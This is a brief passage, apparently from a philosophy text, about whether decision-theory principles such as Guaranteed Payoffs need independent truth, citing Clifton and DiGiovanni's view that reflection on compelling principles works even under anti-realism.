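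An anti-realist can ask what makes such a principle true, since careful people still disagree about Guaranteed Payoffs. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't need to answer this. They think we can reflect on which principles we find most compelling whether or not there is an independent fact to discover, just as someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still ask whether she should care only about her neighbors.
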